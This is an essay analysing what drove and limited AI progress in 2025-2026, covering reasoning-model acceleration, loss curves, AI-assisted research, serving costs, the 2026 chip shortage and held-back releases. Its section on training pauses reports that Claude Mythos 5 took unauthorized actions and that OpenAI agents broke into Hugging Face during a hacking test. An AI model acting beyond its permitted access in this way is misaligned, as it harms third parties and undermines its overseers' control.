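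Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this more carefully. It fits eight kinds of curve to the early part of four sets of results and checks how well each curve predicts the later part. On three of the four, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to all other models. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

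The fourth set came from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI found no acceleration there. This may be because developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions, but there was also only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check. A forecaster who applies the faster trend to legal advice or management assumes that the new training also improves performance there, and Epoch AI's results can't show whether it does.

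### Whether the method came from theory, experiment or cheap compute

Theory contributed little at the start. The basic rule of reinforcement learning, making an action more likely after a good reward, dates from the early 1990s. In January 2022 Google researchers found by experiment that language models solve more problems when their prompts contain examples with the steps written out. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal offered an explanation in 2023, after people had been using the technique for over a year. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it must produce a token. They proved that writing intermediate tokens greatly extends the range of problems a Transformer can solve.

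The basic idea of reinforcement learning on checkable answers was also public. In March 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google described STaR, a method in which a model repeatedly writes out solutions and is trained on those that reach the right answer. It raised a 6-billion-parameter model's score on primary-school arithmetic problems from about 6% to 11%. Two and a half years later, OpenAI used a related approach to solve most of the problems on a difficult competition exam.

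Much of the difference came from better pretrained models. The Google researchers found that writing out the steps helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. DeepSeek reported that its early attempts at reinforcement learning on small models did not improve the models' AIME scores. These findings fit the view that cheaper compute made the method possible, because somebody first had to pay for a model good enough to learn from its own correct answers.

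Compute explains the last two years of the wait for reasoning models less well. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022, and its loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's. DeepSeek's first reasoning run used about 5.3 million attempted solutions. If each had 5,000 tokens, generating them with GPT-4 at its 2023 retail price of $60 per million tokens would have cost about $1.6 million, compared with about $40 million for training GPT-4. Training updates and many failed trials would have added to this, but OpenAI could afford them. It lacked a reliable training method. DeepSeek released a comparable model just four months after o1-preview showed that such a method existed.

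Reasoning models probably arrived at least a year later than they would have if OpenAI had known how to train them when it finished GPT-4. This is one of the clearest recent cases of know-how determining when a capability arrived, though OpenAI could only have gained that know-how by running experiments.

### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining.

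In February 2026 the loss began to fall seven times as fast. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the published models for METR and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterward. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the slower rate and less than one at the faster rate.

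The measurement could account for part of the change. OpenAI admits that its sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. This could happen if OpenAI trained its recent models on more code, which would lower their loss on code more than on other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov checked this for publicly available models by measuring their losses separately on code, web text and a mixture of other material. The three losses rose and fell together, which makes Ord's objection less likely to matter, although OpenAI's models may differ. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it didn't correct for this, the flat part of the curve could be misleading.

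If the acceleration is real, it could have come from larger training runs, better methods, better data, or AI assistance with the research. OpenAI did not publish the models' training compute, so outsiders can't separate these causes. Raschka asked for a version of the chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up, which doesn't require a sudden change in the speed of research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer notes that OpenAI was widely reported to have had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI also had far more chips than it had been able to use well. On this account, it fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had saved up, and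 then did larger training runs over the next five or six months.

A rough calculation supports this. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, so cutting it from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 35 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a developer should manage that in about 16 months, but OpenAI took more than three years. The 2020 law describes web text and may be inaccurate for code, but the calculation suggests that the steep line since February is a late return to the old trend.

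The capability indexes also show no matching break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports one explanation from METR, that models differ in how well they use long outputs. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while a benchmark may let it write thousands. A newly pretrained model could therefore predict much better than an older model with more mature post-training, but gain less from a long chain of reasoning. METR offers this only as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

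Pachocki still regards better prediction as the main source of progress, with other methods mostly "harnessing" it. OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If loss keeps falling at the rate since February, it would go from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months. But nobody has shown how to predict which abilities will appear at which loss. When OpenAI released the chart, Yudkowsky remarked that no one on Earth had predicted this for the earlier models.

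### Anthropic's smaller training runs

Anthropic's own loss curve, published on 4 December 2026, also shows falling loss. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. Public estimates of training compute had usually been too high.

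That is surprisingly little compute. If training compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, it would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP three years later, at least 25 times what most of these Claude models used. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarifying that the Claude figure includes reinforcement learning. McCandlish attributes a large part of the recent gains to better algorithms, which let Anthropic reach a higher level with the same compute or even less (自由時報, *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026).

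Kaplan's statement covers most of the models, but the exceptions may be the most important ones. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training runs, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. He also guessed that Anthropic distilled one of the Claude Opus models from a larger model, in which case part of that Opus model's apparent efficiency came from training the larger one.

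Still, this is strong evidence against forecasts of a model's capability based directly on its training compute, but weaker evidence that compute no longer matters. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which ideas work. A company can keep its final runs small and use most of its chips for experiments.

### Gains at a fixed loss

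Outsiders can measure progress after pretraining more directly for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to about a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each model's pretrained version on recent text that none of them could have trained on, which shows how well it predicted that text. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch AI index from this loss and the model's release date.

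Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so 52% of that pace would have remained if the loss had never improved. Ivanov concludes that a limit on perplexity alone could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for closed models and when developers have to work under such a limit.

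All the models in the sample can reason, so the 6.9 points are improvements made after reasoning was introduced. OpenAI's first gains were much larger. Its scores on Anthropic's version of the index rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, in under a year.

The estimate doesn't show what caused the gains. Later models may have improved through better reinforcement learning, longer chains of reasoning, training material that resembles the benchmarks, or distillation from American models that took far more compute. Several of these require money and chips even though they leave the pretraining loss unchanged, so the half of the gains that came from outside pretraining may not all have come from ideas.

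### AI that speeds up AI research

By late 2026, another possible reason that progress was outpacing compute was that AI systems were doing much of the research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for this work were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence from inside a company. METR had access to internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers have to take the conclusion largely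 on trust. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

A competing explanation does not require help from AI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the acceleration of 2024 was almost entirely OpenAI's, and the Epoch AI scores support this. Between April and December 2024, OpenAI's best score rose from 127 to 142, while Anthropic's rose from 127 to 134. Anthropic's trend steepened only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. If training for reasoning caused the first acceleration, the second could be the same effect reaching Anthropic a year later.

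This objection is serious, since nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024. But the timing doesn't fit perfectly. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before the company's trend changed, so the cause would have to be a later expansion of reasoning training. METR's view deserves some extra weight because it saw internal evidence that outsiders haven't, but the public scores fit both explanations.

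Even if METR is right about AI, the extra experiments needed chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, and borrows a simple model of research from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

progress per year ∝ L^0.55 × R^0.45

L is research labour, human or AI, and R is the compute available for experiments. If AI makes labour twice as productive and R stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. Each unit of compute also becomes more valuable, because there are more ideas to test. If the price of compute stays constant, a company that wants the most progress for its money should double R too, which multiplies the rate of progress by another 2^0.45, or 1.37. Together, the two changes double the rate of progress.

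On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that doubling and compute for 45%. Tadepalli splits METR's 80% in the same proportions, attributing 44% of the total acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute. The remaining 20% has other causes.

The weakest assumption is the constant price. Extra research compute requires either buying scarce chips or taking them from training and customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that Tadepalli checked this assumption and found that AI's share returns to 80% only if the marginal cost of compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. That seems steep for a company whose supply has been growing so fast. Anthropic may instead have adjusted too slowly to reach the ideal balance, but Tadepalli calculates that, for this to be the explanation, it would have to have made less than a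 third of the right adjustment after a full year.

The two estimates partly measure different things. Most of the acceleration could disappear without AI's help, because Anthropic would have had less reason to enlarge its experiments. AI would still have sped up research without the additional compute, but by less. Much of the gain can therefore depend on both AI's help and the additional compute, which is hidden when the gain is divided into percentages.

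Whether compute now limits experiments is unresolved. According to Barlark, METR did not expect compute for experiments to be a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months. Tadepalli thinks this is true only because Anthropic can keep adding chips. One Anthropic researcher told METR that they were no longer short of code, only of "ideas & compute".

The answer depends on how well cheap labour can replace scarce chips. If AI made research labour ten times as productive while research compute stayed fixed, Greenblatt's formula would give 3.5 times the progress, and Whitfill and colleagues' heavier weight on researchers about 4.6 times. If labour and compute have to grow together, as they do when every idea needs its own large experiment, most new ideas would wait for compute and progress would barely speed up. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*,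 Davidson (2026) considers a related obstacle, methods that work only in larger training runs, and expects it to be small.

Better records could narrow the disagreement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* begins to report how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company allocates its compute. If research compute grew as fast as AI's share of the work in 2025 and 2026, Tadepalli's account becomes much more likely. If it grew much more slowly while progress still doubled, AI was getting far more out of each chip than Greenblatt's formula allows.

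## 2025 to 2026: the cost and capacity of serving models

A chip can't run an experiment and serve customers at the same time. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic's spending favors research more heavily. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, according to figures from its stock-market listing prospectus reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The number of people who can use a model, and the price they pay, depend on how much work a developer gets from the chips it reserves for serving.

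### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model answers a request in two stages. In the first, which engineers call prefill, it reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available at once, so the chip can fetch each parameter from memory once and use it on thousands of tokens. The speed of prefill is therefore limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic rather than how fast it can read from memory. During prefill, the model also stores numbers for each token (the "KV cache") so that it can refer back to the prompt without processing it again.

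The model then writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Engineers call this step decoding. The chip fetches the parameters again for every new token, along with everything stored about the conversation, but does only about two operations per active parameter. Its arithmetic units are therefore idle most of the time while data is fetched.

Serving many users together, or batching, makes much better use of the chip. If 100 users are each waiting for their next token, the chip can fetch the parameters once and use them for all 100. But it has to fetch each user's stored context separately, because every conversation is different. A long context is more expensive to serve, since the chip has to fetch more data for every token it generates. A long context also slows prefill, because the model compares each token of the prompt with all the earlier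 ones, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length.

### A worked example on one rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates these costs for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot. The model has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token, and takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. In the calculation, it runs on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 closely linked chips that together can read 576 terabytes per second from memory. Each user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and receives an answer of 1,000.

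For a batch of B users, the work takes these times in milliseconds:

| | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompts | 1 × B | about 1 |
| Writing the answers | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

The rack spends 868 milliseconds fetching the model's parameters. Each fetch of 500 gigabytes takes 0.868 milliseconds, and the rack does this 1,000 times, once for each token in an answer. The 0.5 × B term is the time it spends fetching the users' stored contexts, which average about 280 megabytes each.

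A provider can overlap the two kinds of work. While the memory is busy with one batch's answers, the idle arithmetic units can start reading the next batch's prompts. A full cycle then takes as long as the larger of the two totals:

t = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B)

The rack writes 1,000 × B tokens in each cycle. At an assumed rent of $10 per chip-hour, the rack costs 20 cents a second, which gives these results:

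| Users at once | Cycle time | Tokens written per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | $1.84 |
| 400 | 1.07 s | 374,000 | $0.53 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | $0.30 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 667,000 | $0.30 |

Up to about 870 users, each additional user makes everyone's tokens cheaper, because more people share each fetch of the parameters. Beyond that point the arithmetic units are fully busy, so more users only lengthen the wait. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches this point at only about 130 users. Both crossover points are approximate, and Epoch AI also gives the arithmetic for writing as 0.3 × B, which would move the first to about 1,090 users.

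Most large providers probably also use speculative decoding. A small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so fetching the parameters once can produce several tokens. Epoch AI estimates a theoretical output of 610,000 to 640,000 tokens per second, including this speedup and allowing for work that doesn't overlap perfectly.

Epoch AI compared its theoretical model with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design. The theoretical model overestimated the results fivefold on average, though by less at high throughput. It fit the runs best with arithmetic at 65% of its peak speed, memory at 30%, and an extra delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These adjustments lower the rack's estimated output to 400,000 tokens per second, at a cost of 50 cents per million tokens at the assumed rent. That output is an extrapolation, because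 even the largest runs were much smaller than a full rack.

### Supply and demand for tokens

Nvidia had sold about 48,000 of these racks, including the newer GB300 version, by the end of 2025. They made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that if all of them served Kimi K2.6, they could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Prompts 16 times longer therefore cut output by a factor of 40. Coding agents are expensive to serve because they send long prompts, often containing large parts of a program.

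Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year, in line with the total arithmetic speed of the world's chips. Memory speed is growing slightly faster, at 4.1-fold. Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year, judging by the number of tokens processed at Google and across the industry.

The starting levels are much less certain than the growth rates. One industry estimate put the world's usage at about 5 billion tokens per second, including prompts. If one token in nine was part of an answer, models were generating about 560 million tokens per second, about 1/36 of the capacity for short prompts. At Epoch AI's growth rates, demand would take more than three years to catch up with capacity.

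Epoch AI also estimated potential demand from software engineers, about 14 million of whom use AI every day. If they all used as many tokens as Meta's employees do, or as many as Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion written tokens per second. The top of that range is eight times the capacity for the longest prompts. The estimates therefore allow for anything from years of surplus to a severe shortage in 2026.

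They also assume that every one of these chips is serving customers, although developers use about half of theirs for research. Outsiders also don't know how large the models behind the token counts are. If providers moved many users to small, cheap models, demand for tokens from large models grew by less than tenfold. And a world total doesn't show whether one developer has run out of chips while another has some to spare.

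### The shortage of 2026

The shortage had already begun when Epoch AI published its estimates in May. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price of a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most people in the industry had expected these older chips to get cheaper as better ones arrived. Chips for immediate rental were sold out, and customers had booked all the new capacity due before August or September.

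Rents for newer chips rose even more. The investor Tunguz reports that on Ornn's index, the hourly rent for Nvidia's B200 went from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later. It was $9.07 in late November, according to *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). That was almost four times the early March price, though already down 9% from its peak.

Several other chip rental prices fell at about the same time. Parekh (2026) reports in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of recent Nvidia chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggests that some developers had committed to more servers than they could use.

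Rents for Nvidia's best chips fell 10% in November. SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply rather than weak demand, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). Sellers were offering capacity due in 2027, including some that foreign customers could no longer rent under the new American export rule. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX is one of the main suppliers of rented chips, replied that only clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips were getting cheaper and that rents for large, closely linked clusters were still rising sharply. He has an interest in high rents, but SpaceX was also trying to rent chips to serve its Grok models, so that it could keep its own data centre for training.

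Demand growth may also have slowed by autumn. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). That rate compounds to about 4.4-fold a year, much closer to Epoch AI's estimate of supply growth than to its estimate of demand growth. Revenue is an imperfect guide to usage, though, because Anthropic's prices were falling. Parekh reports that they dropped 49% between late August and late November, while B200 rents rose 48%.

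Epoch AI was therefore right that computing power would stay scarce for much of the year. Its prediction that large models' tokens would get more expensive was less accurate, at least for Anthropic. Anthropic rents most of its chips under long contracts instead of paying the index price, so a jump in rents takes time to reach its costs.

### Limits instead of higher prices

Most users noticed the shortage through usage limits. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes Claude subscribers who used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes in late March. Anthropic told them their allowance would run out faster at peak hours, and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Several weeks earlier, it had also lowered the default amount of thinking in its coding tool.

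Lennart Heim, who researches AI computing, told the magazine that flat-rate plans cause trouble because somebody who uses AI ten times as much costs about ten times as much to serve. A heavy user of email, by contrast, costs the provider little more than a light one. AI companies could raise prices until demand fell to match their capacity, but Heim thought they preferred usage limits because everybody could still try the product.

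The shortage also affected which products people could use:

- OpenAI began to close Sora, its video generator, while its coding assistant was growing quickly. Scientific American links the decision to pressure on compute, but a company may have other reasons to drop a product.
- Google limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because it lacked the capacity to meet demand, as Constantin (2026), in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*, reports. Meta told its staff to use fewer tokens, and Curry (2026), in *Google Limits Meta’s Gemini Access as AI Demand Surges*, adds that some of its projects were late.
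- DeepSeek introduced daily limits for free users in November and cut the longest input to about 40,000 characters. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* bases the explanation in its title on users' complaints, since the company announced nothing.

Some usage limits went up and down within months. OpenAI dropped a five-hour cap on some ChatGPT features over the summer and restored it in late August, according to The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026). Outsiders often can't tell whether a company changes a limit because it lacks chips or because it wants customers to buy a more expensive plan. Competition also affects limits. When Anthropic tightened its limits in the spring, OpenAI promised to double its own, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

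Anthropic's shortage was partly deliberate, because it preferred to turn some customers away for a while rather than risk buying too much compute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could go bankrupt if it bought too much and customers didn't come, and that there was "no hedge on earth" against this. By October Anthropic was taking more risk. It had committed at least $475 billion to future purchases from cloud companies, much of which it must pay whether or not it needs the capacity.

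Anthropic also gave research priority over serving customers. If its chips were interchangeable, moving a quarter of its research compute to customers would have doubled its serving capacity in the first half of 2026. Kahn reports that its revenue for the half-year was 14 times as high as a year earlier, while the cost of serving customers was only 2.35 times as high. Each dollar spent on serving brought in about $6.80. These figures are at odds with Axios's argument in April that AI companies struggle to improve their margins because their costs rise with every customer they win. Anthropic still limited its customers' usage, and it spent much of the difference between its revenue and its serving costs on developing its next models.

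### GPT-4.5 and the size of models

Developers also adapt to limited capacity by training smaller models. When they don't, they may lack the chips to offer a model widely at first, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. OpenAI released it in February 2025 to developers and to subscribers paying $200 a month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a giant, expensive model" and said the company had wanted to include subscribers paying $20 a month but was "out of GPUs". The $20 subscribers got access about a week later, after OpenAI added more chips.

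OpenAI also warned developers at the launch that it might not keep offering them GPT-4.5, because it had to balance serving the model against building new ones. Six weeks later it released GPT-4.1, which it said performed about as well as GPT-4.5 or better on many tasks. GPT-4.1 cost $8 per million output tokens, compared with $150 for GPT-4.5. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.5 to developers that July.

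The price was probably high because GPT-4.5 was too big for the hardware of the time. OpenAI has never published the model's size, but outsiders guess that it has several trillion parameters. A standard server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with five trillion parameters would fill almost eight of these servers before storing any user's conversation, and the links between servers are much slower than those inside one. A GB200 rack has 13,400 gigabytes and could hold the whole model, but Nvidia was only beginning to ship these racks in early 2025.

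Hardware that serves a model slowly also slows its reinforcement learning, because the model generates trial solutions the same way it generates answers for customers. This may be why OpenAI concentrated its reasoning training on smaller models, and why GPT-4.5 scored lower than o1 despite better pretraining.

OpenAI could have served the model more easily a year later. Its computing capacity grew from about 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to company figures cited by Epoch AI, and many of the new chips were better suited to large models. Very large models are now practical, but even larger ones face the same constraint. A developer planning a model has to consider which chips it will have when training ends, because a model that needs the next generation of racks will be expensive to serve until enough of them arrive.

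### The falling price of a given capability

The largest models remain expensive, but older capabilities quickly get cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. By May 2026, Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, which scores 152 on Epoch AI's capability index. Fifteen months earlier, GPT-4.5 cost $150 per million output tokens and scored 137, so the better model cost about 97% less per token.

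The saving per answer is smaller than the saving per token, because Kimi K2.6 reasons before it answers and GPT-4.5 did not. If Kimi K2.6 generates ten times as many tokens, each answer costs about a quarter as much as one from GPT-4.5. A lower profit margin can also reduce the price. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for its GPT models, while Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 at close to cost.

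Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in prices. Chip performance per dollar has been rising about 49% a year, which on a logarithmic scale accounts for 18% of a 9-fold annual fall in price and 6% of a 900-fold one. These shares are approximate because the 49% figure measures arithmetic performance, while generating answers depends more on memory. But chips would have to improve several times faster to explain even half of the largest price falls.

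Most of the rest probably comes from methods and data. Better training data and distillation let a small model match an older large one, and mixture-of-experts designs use fewer parameters for each token. Providers also store parameters in 4 bits, overlap reading with writing, and guess several tokens at a time. These improvements are mostly engineering know-how, and users benefit from them even when chips get more expensive, as they did in 2026.

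### Who has to wait

Serving cost has delayed broad access to models much more than their first release. A developer with too few chips can still release a model to a small number of customers at a high price, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. People on cheap or free plans have to wait, as do those who want to run agents for hours at a time.

First release can still suffer indirectly if a developer trains a smaller model than it otherwise would, or can't afford enough reinforcement learning on a large one. The GPT-4.5 case suggests that users lost little from this in 2025, since they already had o1.

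The wait for broad access depends on how fast prices fall. If a new capability costs ten times too much to include in a free product, it becomes affordable in just over a year when its price falls 9-fold a year, and in about four months when the price falls 900-fold a year. If methods stopped improving and only chips got better, at 49% a year, the wait would be nearly six years. A chip shortage can tighten subscribers' limits for months, but without better methods most people would wait years longer for each new capability.

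## 2026: finished models held back, and slow adoption

Better methods and cheaper chips widen access to a model only after its developer decides to sell it. Several times in 2026, Anthropic or OpenAI had finished a model, or had everything it needed to train one, but chose to wait or was forced to.

### GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI first held back a model for safety reasons in February 2019. It announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version about a twelfth that size because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students at Brown University had already rebuilt GPT-2 with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Holding back any model works only until somebody else can afford to train a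 similar one.

OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public seven months after it finished pretraining the model in August 2022. It spent that time testing the model, with help from more than 50 outside experts, and training it to refuse dangerous requests. Some of this work also made GPT-4 a better product, so caution explains only part of the delay.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to sell to the public. Anthropic gave the model's "large increase in capabilities" as the reason in the system card, the document that describes the model's tests. A limited set of partners could use the model for defensive cybersecurity through a programme called Project Glasswing.

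Anthropic also said it would hold the model back until it had better safeguards to "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", and that it planned to try the safeguards on a less risky Opus model. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, quoted the announcement in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* and thought the risks were credible and the delay reasonable.

After a wait of about two months, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, a model of the same class with filters that block requests for help with hacking or sensitive biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reports that a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted.

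Anthropic said it held Mythos back because of risk. A chip shortage may have made the decision easier, since the company was already tightening its customers' limits that spring, but that is a guess. Anthropic knew fairly well what Mythos could do, but it lacked a reliable way to let ordinary programmers use the model while stopping attackers. The delay gave defenders about two months alone with the model. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trail by six or seven months in cybersecurity, so defenders had perhaps six months in total before anyone could download something comparable.

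### The freeze of June 2026

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the Trump administration used export controls to freeze Anthropic's top models (The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026). The Next Web dates the shutdown to 12 June. An executive order from earlier that month gave the government no way to stop a release, which may explain why officials used a law meant for something else. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose because it cut off allied governments just when they were supposed to be using the model for cyber defence.

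Two days before the freeze, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block models that present "unacceptable risks". But he wanted mandatory third-party testing to establish those risks first, as the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* reports, and no such system existed when the government acted.

A week into the freeze, Mowshowitz's *AI #173* put the chance that it would end by 1 July at just under one half. He also thought users would always find a way round even a better filter on hacking unless Anthropic removed much of Fable's ability to code, because the same coding skills serve attack and defence. The freeze ended, and by November Anthropic was selling a later version, Fable 5.2, to the public.

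This is the clearest case of regulation delaying deployment, because Anthropic had trained the model, had the chips to serve it and wanted to sell it.

### Pauses in training

In late July Anthropic reported two security incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company then stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI had already disclosed a similar pause. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills.

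Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work, so the length of the interruption depended on progress with security. Axios also reports that both companies had begun releasing models to selected partners first and slowing some releases, but that "neither is stopping".

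A longer delay followed in November, when Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety and security measures catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

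*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it grows by a factor of about 1.4 in six weeks. Investors were not worried, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Anthropic's staffing is stronger evidence that it takes the problem seriously. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and is now moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

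Risk was the stated reason for all these pauses. None of them resulted from a lack of chips, and pausing training frees expensive chips for other work.

### Patel's claim about politics

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, instead attributes slow releases to politics, which he claimed in August was becoming a new bottleneck for AI progress, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”*. As evidence, he said that OpenAI had still not released its next generation of models, and that Anthropic had finished training a model called Metis in February but had not officially launched it. He added that the companies had added overly aggressive filters to their models to reassure regulators, which made the models much less useful.

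The June freeze supports his argument, but his two examples are weaker. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, fifteen days after the report. "Metis" may be Mythos under another name, in which case Anthropic had already released a filtered version. The companies also blamed the summer's pauses on their own systems' behaviour, not on politicians. But the motives are hard to separate, because a company that fears a second freeze has good reason to be cautious.

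Perhaps more importantly, Patel also said that the gap between public and internal models was widening, because companies were still using their newest models to improve the next ones. If so, holding back a release delays the public's access but does little to slow AI development.

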